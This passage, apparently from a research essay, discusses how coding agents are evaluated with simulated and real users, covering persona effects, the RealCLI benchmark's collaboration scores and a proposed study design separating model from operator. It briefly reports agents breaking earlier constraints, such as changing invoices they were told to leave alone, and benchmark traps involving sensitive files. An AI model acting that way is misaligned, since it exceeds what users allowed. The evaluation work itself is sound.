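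The simulated user's personality had the largest effect. The researchers wrote three personas for each kind of work, and GPT-4.1's pass rate on coding differed by 21.8 points between the best and the worst. Having a simulated user at all had added only 13 points. Testing with only one persona could have made a user seem to help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the persona. The 21.8 points don't show how much a user's skill matters, because they come from three descriptions given to a language model, and nobody has shown that real developers differ in the same ways.

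GPT-4.1 was the agent, the simulated user and the default judge in this comparison. An agent may interpret messages unusually well when the same model wrote them, and a judge that is also the same model may miss the same errors as the agent. Wang and colleagues add that simulated users tend to behave alike and to be too cooperative. Real users have expectations they never mention, and they change their minds. The simulated user also has the advantage of prepared information, while a real user often doesn't know which fact the agent is missing.

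Help from the user also did not improve the results of an agent too weak to use it. Llama 3.1 8B solved 2 of the 115 coding tasks alone and 2 with a simulated user, although the user took 41% of the steps.

### Separate scores for the work and the collaboration

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more tightly scripted user and newer models. The benchmark has 101 command-line tasks, each in two versions. In the solo version, the agent gets all the requirements at the start. In the other, a simulated user reveals them gradually and creates situations that test the agent's behaviour. For example, the user might revise a requirement halfway through or ask the agent to bundle files that turn out to be sensitive.

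The researchers tested 11 models in three harnesses, which makes 33 configurations. For each one they report task success and a separate score for collaboration, based on whether the agent keeps the user informed, accepts direction, checks its work, is honest about risks and asks before doing anything dangerous. They multiply collaboration by success with the user to get a combined score. These are six of the 33:

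| Model and harness | Success alone | Success with user | Collaboration | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Terminus-2 | 65.4% | 62.4% | 60.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Codex | 45.5% | 61.2% | 57.5% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 56.4% | 57.4% | 53.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 61.4% | 62.4% | 43.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Terminus-2 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 14.6% | 8.0% |
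| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 58.5% | 49.5% | 17.1% | 8.5% |

Opus 5 in Terminus-2 and DeepSeek in Codex complete the same number of tasks with the user, but their collaboration scores differ by 17 points. DeepSeek's collaboration score falls from 53.5% to 14.6% when only the harness changes, so the score reflects the model and harness together.

The collaboration score exaggerates such differences. An agent passes a situation only if it meets every requirement on a checklist, and it gets credit for a type of situation only if it passes at least 75% of the time. An agent that passed every type 74% of the time would score zero, while one that passed 75% of the time would score 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on safety in two harnesses because it fell below 75% on every type of safety situation, but it may still have behaved safely some of the time.

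Other results don't depend on that cut-off. Across the models, agents followed successive changes to the requirements 98.8% of the time, but they kept to earlier constraints only 54.4% of the time and handled conflicts between old and new instructions 29.3% of the time. For example, an agent may switch to the shop's time zone when asked, but also change old invoices it was told earlier to leave alone.

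Liu and colleagues also found that 91% of successful runs with a user failed at least one collaboration check. Each task contains six test situations, so even an agent that handled each one correctly two-thirds of the time would still fail at least one in about 91% of runs (1 − 0.67⁶).

On average, the scripted user barely changed the success rate. In Claude Code, agents finished 47.4% of tasks alone and 46.8% with the user, with 17.9% of runs changing from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure. The user mostly supplies, bit by bit, requirements that the solo agent had from the start, and some of its messages are traps. The comparison therefore measures how well an agent copes with getting its instructions in pieces, not how much a good operator would help by contributing ideas, noticing mistakes and stopping a bad plan.

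### Judgments from people at work

Copilot Arena, a 2025 platform, collected developers' preferences inside their code editors as they worked on everyday coding tasks. Wang and colleagues report that these preferences differed substantially from the rankings on fixed benchmarks.

The people and the tasks were real, but preference is an imperfect measure of how good the result is. A developer who picks the tidier of two suggestions may find a bug in it a week later. She may also like a model because its style is familiar. Since users bring their own tasks, a platform like this also has to collect a large number of choices before the differences between tasks average out.

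Later work has looked at users' behaviour instead of asking them to choose. Cursor analysed more than 400 million decisions a day to accept or reject its autocomplete suggestions, and found that the timing of a suggestion, which a pass rate doesn't measure, mattered as much as its content. A 2025 method called PULSE trains a model to predict users' satisfaction from records of their sessions with agents, so that researchers can estimate the effect of a design change without asking every user. If satisfied users sometimes misjudge the quality of the work, PULSE's predictions will reflect the same mistakes.

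### A design that separates the model from the operator

To measure how much depends on the model and how much on the person, a study needs to have the same people use several models on comparable tasks. It could, for example, use 40 developers, four models and 16 tasks of about two hours each.

Every developer does all 16 tasks in random order, using each model for four of them. The organisers assign models to tasks at random, but balance the assignments so that ten developers do each task with each model. Each task is repeated only by different developers, because someone who did it twice would remember the solution.

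A few rules would avoid problems that have spoiled other studies:

- The tasks come from real projects' to-do lists, and nobody screens them by whether models can solve them.
- Developers can't decline or swap a task after learning which model they will use.
- The harness, model versions and effort levels stay fixed.
- Everyone practises with all four models first, since someone who has spent a year with Claude may otherwise make Claude look better.
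- Maintainers score the finished work from 0 to 100 without knowing who did it or with which model.

The analysis then treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + task + model + operator + match between model and operator + chance

The *match*, which statisticians call an interaction, is how much better or worse a person does with a particular model than you would expect from the averages for both. Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, use two of the models for four tasks each, and the scores are already adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks:

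| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Ben | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Each developer would lose 20 points by choosing the wrong model, even though the models would tie on a leaderboard. In this table, the model effect is 0, the operator effect is 5 points either side of the average, and the effect of the match between operator and model is 10 points either side. Squaring these gives variances of 0, 25 and 100.

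Part of each variance is due to chance. If a single score has a standard deviation of 20, an average over four tasks has a variance of 20² ÷ 4 = 100. Each effect combines four such averages, so chance adds about 4 × 100 ÷ 4² = 25 to each squared effect. Subtracting 25 leaves nothing for the model, nothing for the operator and 75 for the match between them. Ana's lead over Ben may therefore be entirely due to chance, but the effect of the match probably isn't. With only two people, even that conclusion is uncertain, which is why the full design has 40.

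Developers are good at different kinds of work. Luu knows some who work very fast and successfully with almost no understanding of what the agent is doing, but he thinks their method wouldn't suit his problems, nor his method theirs. The 16 tasks could therefore be divided into four kinds, such as bug fixes and new features, with each developer doing one task of each kind with each model. Otherwise the analysis would treat a developer's talent for databases, for example, as random variation.

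The organisers could also learn *how* developers help by saving each developer's first message and running the agent on it five times with no further input. The variation among the five runs shows how much of the result is luck. If these runs beat an agent given only the original task text, the developer wrote a better specification. If the developer's full session does better still, the rest of the gain came from corrections and checking.

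The 640 sessions would take 1,280 hours. Paying participants for that time would cost $64,000 at the $50 an hour METR paid in its second trial, or $192,000 at its original rate of $150, plus the cost of the models.

CentaurEval, HAS-Bench and RealCLI don't show how the same person performs with different models, because CentaurEval gave all its human operators one model and the other two tested many models without human operators. METR's November pilot and the experiment that Riedl and Weidmann analysed both assigned models to people at random, but each person used only one, so the results can't distinguish a good operator from a good match between person and model. In Hua's study the same developers used two models, but they all switched at the same time and did different work before and after.
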